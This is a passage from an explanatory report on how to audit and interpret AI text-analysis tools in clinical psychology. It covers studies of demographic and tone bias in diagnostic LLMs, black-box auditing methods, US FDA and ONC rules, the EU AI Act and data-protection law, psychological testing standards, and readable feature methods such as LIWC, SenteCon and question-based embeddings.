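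Some of this could be defended, since a doctor may reasonably consider how common each illness is among people like the patient when symptoms are ambiguous. But that can't explain why the models never diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 attempts. Human clinicians tend to make the opposite error, diagnosing depression more readily in women than in men with the same symptoms. The test also required the models to give one diagnosis without any explanation, so they couldn't express doubt. The ten models included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The researchers chose models that the public and low-budget clinics use, and left out GPT-5.

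Results for GPT-5 and other recent models vary with the task. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy when it diagnosed from text, and a few small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the three models, four of 108 comparisons reached significance, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on dental X-rays with a description of the patient. Claude rated women's prognosis 0.04 points better than men's on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.4 showed no such difference. Differences this small would rarely change a patient's treatment, but neither result shows that the same models would treat an ambiguous psychiatric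 case evenly.

### The same symptoms in a different tone

Patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways without changing the medical content. Some changes concerned gender, others made the tone more anxious or dramatic, and the rest were typographical, such as typos, extra spaces or all capitals. The researchers tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Dramatic language had the largest effect, shifting the advice on whether to manage the problem at home by about 13%. Extra spaces alone shifted it by about 6% and led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

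Doctors might be just as sensitive to tone as LLMs, so a later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested both. Ten physicians and five LLMs decided whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see somebody in person, or needed a test or referral. The majority vote of three physicians on the original text served as the correct answer. On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with that answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the same patients wrote more colourfully, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original texts but never lost more than 4 points. A hospital that chose by accuracy on the original texts would have picked GPT-4o, the model behind the Kenyan advisory tool, without learning that it was sensitive to tone.

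GPT-4o did the rewriting automatically, so it might have altered the medical facts. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across the changes in gender and tone, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. The physicians' stability in this analysis is less informative because the researchers selected the cases for it.

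Altered messages led the models in the 2025 study to recommend less care, but made those in the 2026 study more likely to recommend unnecessary care. A clinic therefore can't correct for tone by making the model more cautious in every case. All five models in the 2026 study date from 2024 or 2025, so we don't know whether the strongest current models have the same weakness.

### Questioning a model from outside

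None of the tests of clinical LLMs required access to a model's parameters. The tester takes a case, changes one thing, submits both versions and compares the answers. LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester also has to repeat the questions or reduce the randomness. McCalla and colleagues used a setting that makes answers nearly constant. If the answers still differ consistently over many pairs, the change caused the difference. The comparison does not show why the answer changed, or whether it should have. A patient's sex is irrelevant to a sprained ankle but may matter for chest pain, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which changes should make no difference.

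Comparing pairs works for one cue at a time. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, varied several at once and summarised the results in a formula. In one experiment they invented 20,000 patients with random combinations of age, sex, race (Black or White) and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. They asked three LLMs to estimate each patient's kidney function, and fitted to the answers a formula of the kind that doctors use:

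estimate = constant × creatinine terms × a^age × b (if female) × c (if Black)

Here, c is a model's estimate of kidney function for a Black patient divided by its estimate for an otherwise identical White patient, so c is 1 if race makes no difference. A 2009 equation used 1.159, but medical societies have since abandoned the adjustment because it has no scientific basis and can hide kidney disease in Black patients. For GPT-4, c was 1.153, so an estimate of 55 for a White patient would become about 63 for a Black patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was further from 1 than the old equation, at 1.227, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was at 1.008. These are old models, and the figures may not apply to their successors.

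The formula is a simple imitation of a black box, which is what Rudin warns against. But the correlations that made the imitation of COMPAS misleading are absent here, because Han and colleagues drew each characteristic at random, so race was unrelated to creatinine. Still, the value of c is an average that may not hold for every kind of patient, and the formula can only contain factors the researchers chose to vary. They warn that finding no bias this way does not prove there is none.

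An LLM can also choose the questions itself. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 patient characteristics, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients. Others treated an established risk factor as protective, like the asthma rule, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. The flaws were large. For example, the underestimated groups had one point subtracted on the additive scale used for the pneumonia model, enough to turn a risk of 23% into 10%.

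GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but could not see the models' internals and did not know which had a planted flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models (96%). All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The false alarms are harder to count. Astra reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models' behaviour. Of these, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, such as a slight step in a curve, or something true only of certain patients. The other 164 failures, 15% of the reports checked, described problems that the program could not find in the model. When Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But it also reported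 problems in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw, and in 11 of those audits the program could not find the first problem listed. A hospital that received such a list would have to check every item.

When Liu and Yang also gave Astra the internal numbers of the two unaltered neural networks, its descriptions of them became only marginally more accurate. These networks were small, with at most 64 units, so the result may not carry over to an LLM. It still weakens one argument for interpretable models, that somebody has to read a model to discover an error like the asthma rule. An outsider can vary each of the 25 named inputs and see how the output changes.

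### Cues that nobody varies

The stroke audit had two advantages that a test of a text model usually lacks. First, Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple script written for the same three kinds found all 24 planted flaws. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show what an LLM would find without being told what to look for. Second, the stroke models had a fixed list of inputs. A patient's message has no such list. Its length, spelling, spacing, tone and order of topics could all affect the answer, alone or in combination. A tester who tried every race, gender and income but never added a stray space would have missed the effect of spacing.

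Researchers can vary a cue that matters and still miss its influence if they test it only in cases where it has no effect. If McCalla and colleagues had used only their clear descriptions of anorexia, they would have varied race hundreds of times and concluded that it made no difference.

Researchers had worked with DAIC-WOZ for about ten years before Burdisso and colleagues reported the problem with Ellie's questions. Their main experiment only requires deleting one speaker from the transcripts, so anyone could have run it earlier. They tried it because systems that used Ellie's questions scored suspiciously well. To find out which questions were responsible, they used a model whose word-by-word probabilities they could read. A readable text model can therefore be useful even if a clinic never uses it for patients, because it can suggest which cue to vary in the black box's input.

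## What must a text-analysis tool show before a clinic or an assessor may rely on it?

The main US and EU rules on these tools mostly require documentation of a tool's purpose, training data and test results. Some also entitle the person affected to an explanation, but none requires an interpretable model. Psychology's professional standards call for evidence that a score is suitable for its intended use. Such documents could easily have missed the effect of Ellie's questions or of stray spaces, so a clinic also needs checks it can run itself.

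### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline. It must support the professional's judgement without replacing it. It must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets these conditions, counts psychologists and clinical social workers as health professionals.

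Software that fails a condition of the exemption remains a device, and the FDA can require the company to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. The law therefore favors transparent tools but still lets companies sell opaque ones if they meet the FDA's requirements. Software that advises patients directly cannot qualify for the exemption.

To help clinicians review a tool's output, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, the information it needs, how they built it, the data they relied on and the results of validation studies. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA recommends this even for complex or proprietary software. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

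A black box could meet most of this list, because the FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a general approach that a developer may describe. But a general description is not always enough, as one of the FDA's examples shows. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Although the developer states its purpose, users and patient population, the software fails because the clinician cannot see which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. An LLM can easily name some key variables, but the FDA sets no test of whether those variables influenced its recommendation.

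Two other examples show what the FDA means by the basis of a recommendation. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient. The program for cancer drugs passes because it gives the clinician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and adds the warnings from the drug labels. The program for depression treatments fails because it does none of this. Reviewing the studies lets a clinician check whether the advice is good, which Hatherley and colleagues would call its justification, and this matters more than how the software arrived at the ranking.

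Urgent uses fail the review condition however good the documentation is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to read it. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may escape device regulation, but the same program may be regulated if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA bases this distinction on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. According to the FDA, the bias increases when there is little time to consider other information.

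The FDA issued this guidance twice in January 2026. In the 6 January version, it moved most of the language about urgency to the review condition but left a reference under the condition about supporting judgement, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted that reference in the 29 January version. Under the guidance, the FDA also does not enforce device rules against software that recommends a single option, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

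The review condition concerns whether the software is meant to let clinicians review its advice. A clinician with plenty of time and full documentation may still accept the advice without reviewing it, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

### A federal disclosure rule that is about to end

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alert. These include the tool's developer and funder, intended use, known risks,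 training data and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the list covers the use of demographic and social data, and that users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. The resulting document is known as a model card, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label.

ONC has now abolished the model card requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of the new rule, HTI-5, so the old duties formally still apply in early December. ONC first proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It eventually dropped only 14, but still removed the model cards.

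Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This is a good objection, because a committee may use a card once, before purchase, and still protect every later patient.

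A tool that meets the four conditions is exempt from FDA device review, so the agency does not check its documentation before sale. Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing them into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. A clinician could not learn even from a complete card why the tool flagged a particular patient, because the rule required documentation only of the tool as a whole.

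### What European law gives the user and the patient

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment before sale, and AI used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret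 its output and override it. A black box could satisfy both articles if it came with good instructions and a workable way to override it.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on a high-risk use listed in the annex and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient therefore has no claim under Article 86 if their doctor's diagnostic program is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

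The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for products. A clinic should check which date applies to its tool before counting on these protections.

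Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that people in this position are entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

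Under the ruling, an interpretable model is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass the Court's test. A company that publishes the weights of a readable formula could fail if the applicant couldn't understand them. The owner of a black box might pass by changing one fact about the applicant, rerunning the model and reporting the new result. The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court treated a score as such a decision when the company receiving it relied on it heavily. A clinic that sends a letter to everyone who scores above a threshold may therefore come under the rule even if staff sign the letters.

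### What psychologists ask of a test

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies published jointly in 2014, describe what the profession expects of test scores, though they are not law. They require evidence for each intended interpretation and use of a score, so evidence that an estimate tracks average mood in a survey is not enough for a clinic to use it for referrals. Developers must also document how precise the scores are, how they set any cut-off, and whether the scores are fair to different groups.

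Two of these standards fit text analysis closely. If an algorithm scores complex responses, such as essays, its developers should document what responses at each score level look like, along with the theory and data that support the algorithm. If decisions depend on a cut-off score, the developers should report the typical error near it, since an average over the whole scale may hide a larger error there. Developers need more than an accuracy figure to meet either standard, but they can meet both with a black-box model.

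Under the American Psychological Association's (APA) ethics code, psychologists who use an automated scoring service remain responsible for applying and interpreting the results, and they should choose the service based on evidence that it is valid. In its 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology, the APA adds that psychologists should tell clients about their use of AI, obtain informed consent, examine tools for bias and not let the tools replace their own judgement. A psychologist can't fulfil these duties if the vendor refuses to disclose how it tested the tool.

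### From rules to checks

The table lists requests that a clinic can make of a vendor, based on these rules and on the failures found in research. They go beyond what any one law requires, and the numbers in them are suggestions.

| Requirement | What the clinic should receive | A check it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | Scores for parts that a clinician can dispute, such as sleep or appetite, and the rule that combines them | Rewrite only what the person said about sleep. The sleep score should change and the others should barely move |
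| A link from each score to a passage | The words behind each score, shown in context | Open 50 links and judge whether each passage supports its score. Then delete the passage and rerun the tool |
| A fixed model version and prompt | The exact version, the full prompt and notice of any change | Keep 100 transcripts and rescore them after each update. Count the decisions that change |
| Repeatability | The share of decisions that differ when nothing has changed | Score the same 100 transcripts twice, then again with a second transcription |
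| Stated population and known failures | Who was in the test data, in which language and setting, and where the tool did badly | Compare the tool with questionnaires or clinical interviews for the clinic's own patients |
| Uncertainty | A range for each score, and the typical error near the cut-off | Count how often the questionnaire total falls inside the range |
| Results by group | Missed cases and false alarms for each group, with the number of people | Change only the patient's background in ambiguous cases and compare the answers |
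| A record that allows appeal | The text, version, prompt, output, cut-off and name of the person who decided | Ask someone uninvolved to reconstruct a decision from six months ago and correct one wrong entry |

When a tool links a score to an interview passage, the link needs two checks, because a plausible quotation may have had no effect on the score. The first is to read the passage and judge whether it supports the score. The second is to delete the passage and rerun the tool. This gives some evidence of whether the model used the passage, although the score may stay the same if the information also appears elsewhere in the interview. Some methods for producing named features allow these checks more directly than others.

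Keeping the same version is easiest for a hospital that runs its own model, as the one in Brussels does. A clinic that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to keep the old version available. The prompt must also stay the same, because even the order of the answer letters affected the results in Lin's tests.

A small test can make a tool look more reliable than it is. Suppose a clinic scores 100 transcripts twice and no decision changes. If 3% of decisions were unstable, the chance of seeing no change would still be about 5% (0.97^100), so the clinic can only conclude that the true rate is probably below 3%. Results for groups of people are often even less certain. The study by Tieleman and colleagues had 10 false alarms among 29 users with minimal symptoms (34%), but with so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 53%. Splitting the 29 by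 race or age would leave too few people in each group for a useful comparison, which is why the table requires the number of people as well as the percentage.

An average error is also more useful when the vendor converts it into the chance of a wrong decision. An average error of 3.7 points on the PHQ-8 is typical of the best text-only models. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the estimate, their standard deviation is 3.7 × √(π/2), or about 4.6 points. A person with an estimate of 12 has roughly a 30% chance of a questionnaire total below a cut-off of 10, and a person with an estimate of 16 has about an 8% chance. Real errors don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a clinic should measure the error near its own cut-off.

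Recording both the AI's answer and the final decision is useful beyond individual appeals, because it lets people calculate how often the two differ. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

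A tool can pass every check in the table and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a "sleep" score may be repeatable, well documented and linked to real quotations, yet reflect how much a person complains in general. Detecting this requires a validity study, which compares the score with other measures of sleep and of complaining.

### Different readers need different information

Few readers need the whole table. A clinician seeing a patient needs the passage a score is based on, a note of any missing data and a warning when the estimate is close to the cut-off. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened model cards, which is a reason to put this information next to the score. The FDA advises developers to avoid information overload by showing what matters most to the decision first and making further detail available.

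The committee that buys the tool has more time and must decide whether anyone in the hospital should use it at all. It needs to know who the tool was tested on, how it performed for each group, and how the vendor plans to update it. A passage from one patient's interview would be little help with that decision.

Patients need to know that a tool contributed, what it took from their words and how to correct a mistake. C-203/22 points towards a short statement, for example that the estimate would have been 7 instead of 11 without the answers about a past illness. A patient can then reply that the illness ended ten years ago. A table of error rates would not help with this complaint, although a patient deciding whether to consent to the tool might well want one.

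Researchers and developers looking for faults need the most detail, such as the word-by-word probabilities that exposed the problem with Ellie's questions. Displaying them would probably mislead a busy clinician, who might mistake each highlighted word for a symptom.

Even a single reader may need more than one kind of information. A physician checking the Brussels assistant's answers for omissions would need to know which documents it had consulted and which parts of the record it had not searched.

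### The interview and the referral again

Suppose a clinic wants to use one of Lin's LLM set-ups to decide whom to refer for an assessment. Half of those set-ups flagged a person with only mild symptoms.

Fixing the model and prompt would stop the answer from changing from week to week, but it might still be wrong for this person every time. A score for each of the eight items, linked to passages in the interview, would help more, because a clinician could see which items pushed the total over 10 and whether the person was talking about the last two weeks or their teens. The clinic should also rerun the interview without the lines spoken by Ellie, the animated interviewer. It would also need results from its own patients, since people who talk to an animated character for a research project may describe their problems differently from people seeking help.

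How the law treats a tool depends on details of its design. In the United States, a tool that gives a clinician item scores and passages from a transcript might qualify for the exemption. One that diagnoses depression from the sound of the voice probably would not, since the FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from recorded coughs or sentences as a device. Software that books the referral itself also does more than support the clinician's judgement. In the EU, a fully automatic referral decision could give the patient a right to the kind of explanation described in C-203/22, if it affects the patient significantly enough.

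The estimates are typically off by 4 to 5 points, so the clinic has little reason to act on any estimate between about 6 and 14. It can ask patients in that range to fill in the PHQ-8 itself. This would also be the easiest way for anyone to appeal a score they dispute. A vendor should therefore have to show what the text score adds when patients could just answer the questionnaire, such as finding people whom nobody would otherwise have asked.

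## How can text be turned into features that a person can read?

A feature is a number that describes one aspect of a text, such as how much a patient talks about poor sleep. Readable tools usually compute named features, then combine them in a simple formula, most often a weighted sum. The formula is easy to follow in nearly all of these tools, but the way they compute features varies a lot. A tool can count words from a list, compare a text with the typical meaning of a category, ask an LLM a fixed set of questions, or use features found inside a language model. Word counts are the only features whose computation a person can check completely, but they are usually the least accurate.

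### Counting words from a list

A lexicon is a list that assigns words to named categories. The standard one in psychology is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which experts compiled by hand. Lin and Morency used the 2015 version, which has 6,548 words in 85 categories. Thirty-three of the categories are grammatical, and most of the other 52 concern psychology and social life. Empath, a newer lexicon, has 16,159 words in 194 categories. Its developers chose a few starting words for each category, and software added related ones.

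The software looks up each word of a text and adds one to the count for every category that contains it. It then divides each count by the length of the text, so that long and short texts can be compared. If 30 words of a 1,000-word interview are in the negative emotion category, the score is 3%. A reader can check that score by reading each of the 30 words in its sentence.

Counting words one at a time also causes the method's typical errors. "I'm sad" and "I'm not sad any more" both add one to the count for sadness. "Cool" counts the same whether it describes a calm person or an impressive film. Some developers have added rules that adjust the score when a negation is near a listed word, but people have to write these rules, which limits their use. Others also count unlisted words with embeddings close to a listed word's. This fills gaps in the vocabulary but still ignores the rest of the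 sentence.

Lin and Morency measured how much accuracy is lost by using LIWC scores instead of a language model's embeddings. They trained a weighted sum of LIWC's 52 topical scores to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It was right for 67.8% of the sentences, when guessing would get about half. A weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding from MPNet, a language model, was right for 89.5%. They also tested both methods on identifying the emotion in each line of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. The LIWC scores were right for 46.5% of the lines, slightly worse than always choosing the most common emotion (48.1%), and MPNet was right for 58.9%. LIWC may be able to do better than this, since Lin and Morency left out its grammatical categories.

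### Comparing a sentence with a category

Lin and Morency's own method, SenteCon, keeps LIWC's category names but stops counting words. A language model computes an embedding for every word in a category, and the software averages these embeddings, number by number, into a centroid. The centroid represents the category's typical meaning. The model then embeds a new sentence, and the sentence's score for the category is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

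similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that "sad" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and "crying" has (0.8, 0.4). The centroid for sadness is then (0.9, 0.3). Let the centroid for friends be (0.3, 0.9), and let the sentence "I cried when my friends left" have the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The sentence's embedding has a length of 1 and each centroid a length of about 0.95, so the scores are:

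sadness = (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.95 ≈ 0.95

friends = (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) / 0.95 ≈ 0.82

A final layer combines the scores in a weighted sum. With weights of 4 for sadness and −3 for friends, the total is 4 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.82 = 1.34.

The weights are as easy to read as with a lexicon, but the scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.82 cannot be traced to a list of words, and it does not mean that 82% of the sentence is about friends. Anyone who disputes the score would have to examine the embeddings, which a person cannot read.

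The scores take account of context. Lin and Morency tested five words with two common meanings. For "cool", the scores had a similarity of 0.42 to those of words with the meaning intended in the sentence, and 0.29 to those of words with the other meaning. However, they acknowledge that the method may put similarly worded sentences in the same category even if only one contains "not". They think the centroids remain useful because most sentences in the model's training text are not negated, but a patient who says "I never feel hopeless" may still not get a sensible score.

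To find out whether the category names fit, Lin and Morency asked people to rate 100 sentences from *Friends*. Six people rated each sentence from 0 to 2 on each of the 52 categories. SenteCon's scores agreed with the average ratings significantly better than LIWC's counts did. This is good evidence that SenteCon captures more of what people see in a sentence, although lines from a sitcom may be easier to judge than clinical interviews.

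SenteCon classified 86.5% of sentences in the film reviews correctly, 3 percentage points less than MPNet, but only 47.7% of the emotions in *Friends*, no better than always giving the most common answer. A variant, SenteCon+, builds each centroid from whole sentences that contain a listed word and come from the same kind of text as the task. It reached 88.0% on the reviews and 54.6% on the emotions.

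The loss in performance seems to disappear with fine-tuning, which means training the language model further on labelled examples of the task. On the reviews, fine-tuned SenteCon and fine-tuned MPNet both reached 93.4%. On the emotions, fine-tuned SenteCon+ reached 59.9% and fine-tuned MPNet 59.8%. Lin and Morency conclude that their method makes a language model interpretable without reducing its performance.

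But in the rating study, category scores from the model fine-tuned on the *Friends* data agreed with the human raters significantly less than LIWC's plain word counts did. Lin and Morency say the reason is not obvious. One possibility is that fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings to separate the labels, so that every category score partly reflects the label. Readers could then misunderstand a weight on "friends", because the score it multiplies would no longer measure talk about friends. For healthcare and psychology, Lin and Morency suggest SenteCon+ without fine-tuning, which is 5.4 points less accurate on the film reviews than the fine-tuned version.

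### Asking thousands of yes/no questions

A question such as "Does the patient describe waking during the night?" can be more precise than a category name such as "sleep". Several research groups therefore represent a text by the answers to thousands of yes/no questions about it, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) compared ways of turning text into features on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A method scores higher the more closely its ranking of the pairs matches people's ranking, up to 100 for a perfect match. Simple word counts scored 56.2. A set of 10,654 questions written by GPT-4 scored 65.2, and a later set of 9,614 questions, designed to distinguish between groups of texts, scored 77.6. The best black-box embedding scored 85.9.

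Wang and colleagues came closer, with 82.8, by replacing the questions with 500 texts chosen to differ as much as possible from one another. They recorded how similar a new text is to each of these. This method needs far fewer numbers, but they concede that it is less interpretable, because a reader cannot tell from a similarity of 0.83 alone what two texts have in common.

A list of 10,000 answers is also too long for a person to read. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, tried to fix this by arranging the questions in four levels. They sorted about 6.8 million texts into 40 groups by their embeddings, split each group into five, and then split the resulting groups the same way twice more. For each group, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten questions meant to get a "yes" for texts inside the group and a "no" for texts outside it. After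 they removed near-duplicates, the top level had 213 general questions and the bottom level had 13,914 specific ones.

The software also links each specific question to a more general one that should follow from it. To explain why two texts count as similar, the software collects the questions answered "yes" for both and shows their general versions, which shortens the list. Oda and colleagues found the best balance between accuracy and the amount of reading at the third level, with 3,462 questions. The fourth level added a lot of reading and very little accuracy.

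The shorter list is partly a simplification. A language model judged that the general question followed from the specific one in more than two-thirds of cases for many pairs of levels, but in a substantial minority it may not. In one example, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" replaces a question about health or medical conditions, but the two are not quite the same.

The answers are less transparent than the questions. For a new text, a separate small statistical model predicts the answer to each question from a black-box embedding, because thousands of LLM calls per text would cost too much. These models are trained on an LLM's answers for about 100 texts. In the same example, the predicted answer to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" was "yes" for a seven-word search query about low blood pressure. The method also scored best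 when an estimated probability of 30% was enough for a "yes", and Oda and colleagues warn that such a low threshold can produce answers that a person would reject. They checked only samples of the questions by hand.

*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar shortcut in social science. One LLM writes multiple-choice questions about a topic, and another answers them for a selection of documents. A statistical model then learns typical patterns of answers, called "narratives", describes each document as a mixture of them, and predicts the answers for documents that no LLM has processed. Researchers can read the questions and the patterns, and they can ask the LLM to name the passage that supports each answer it gave. The statistical model's predicted answers are estimates.

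### Twenty-three questions about depression

An LLM can read a text and answer a short list of questions chosen by experts. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) wrote 23 questions for an LLM to answer about the interviews in DAIC-WOZ. Eight cover the symptoms in the PHQ-8, for example "How much does Participant express feeling tired or having little energy?" Five concern language, such as how negative the person's tone is. The other ten concern cognitive distortions, habits of thought that therapists often work on in depressed patients, such as expecting disaster without evidence.

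For each question, the researchers gave Llama 3.1, an open LLM with 70 billion parameters, the interview and asked for only a score from 0 to 10. They then used 140 interviews to fit a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the 23 scores that best predicts the PHQ-8 total. For example, if the weight for sleep were 0.8, a sleep score two standard deviations above average would add 1.6 points to a person's predicted total.

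On 46 interviews kept out of training, the readable method's predictions missed the PHQ-8 total by 2.91 points on average. The researchers also tested a direct method, in which they asked the LLM a single question about how severe the person's depressive symptoms were and used a regression to convert the answer into PHQ-8 points. This method missed by 3.51 points. On 86 further interviews from E-DAIC, with the automatic interviewer, the readable method missed by 2.86 points and the direct method by 3.87. The readable method's errors were also lower than the 3.55 to 3.85 points that Tieleman and colleagues gave for the strongest text-only models.

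The true advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the error on the 46 interviews rose to 3.22. When they let the LLM's answers vary at random and repeated the process ten times, the error ranged from 2.85 to 3.45. All of these errors are still lower than the direct method's 3.51, but that figure comes from a single wording of its question, and another wording might have lowered it.

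The input also included the interviewer's lines. The prompt introduces the text as an interview between "Ellie" and "Participant", and Lee and colleagues dropped three people because Ellie's words were missing from their transcripts. Burdisso and colleagues showed that Ellie's follow-up questions can reveal a past diagnosis, so the LLM may have rated some people as more depressed because of what Ellie asked them. The direct method also received Ellie's lines, so the comparison is fair, but the errors may be higher in a setting without such questions. The researchers could test this by rerunning the 23 questions on the participants' words alone.

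The 15 extra questions contributed little. With only the eight symptom scores, the error rose from 2.91 to 2.97 on the 46 interviews and from 3.07 to 3.14 on a subset of 56 E-DAIC interviews. Eight scores that correspond to the items of a familiar questionnaire would be much easier for a clinic to check than 23. Fewer weights should also be more stable, since 140 interviews are not many for estimating 23 weights.

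Even a weighted sum can be hard to interpret when its features overlap. People who talk about low mood also tend to use negative language and dwell on bad news, so the regression can shift weight between these scores with little effect on its predictions. Lee and colleagues therefore judged importance by how strongly each score correlates with the model's prediction. Depressed mood correlated most strongly (0.89), followed by negative tone (0.83) and sleep (0.82). But a score with zero weight can still correlate with the prediction because it rises and falls with other scores. The correlations therefore can't explain what raised a particular patient's estimate. That requires multiplying each weight by the patient's own score.

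Nobody can follow how the LLM arrived at each rating. It returned only a number, so a sleep score of 8 comes without the passage behind it. A clinic would have to ask for that passage separately and test it. The ratings also varied in quality. Seven of the eight symptom scores correlated with people's own answers to the matching PHQ-8 items. The score for slowed or agitated movement did not, which is unsurprising for a rating made from a transcript. On the question about self-focused language, 137 of 140 people scored 8. Lee and colleagues had nothing to compare the cognitive distortion scores with.

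### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, the final prediction uses only scores for named concepts. Lee and colleagues' method has this form, because the regression gets only 23 scores from the interview. In the usual version, developers train a neural network to produce the concept scores and a simple formula to turn them into a prediction. This lets a clinician correct a mistaken score. If the tool has recorded a fever the patient did not have, the clinician can set that score to zero and see whether the diagnosis changes.

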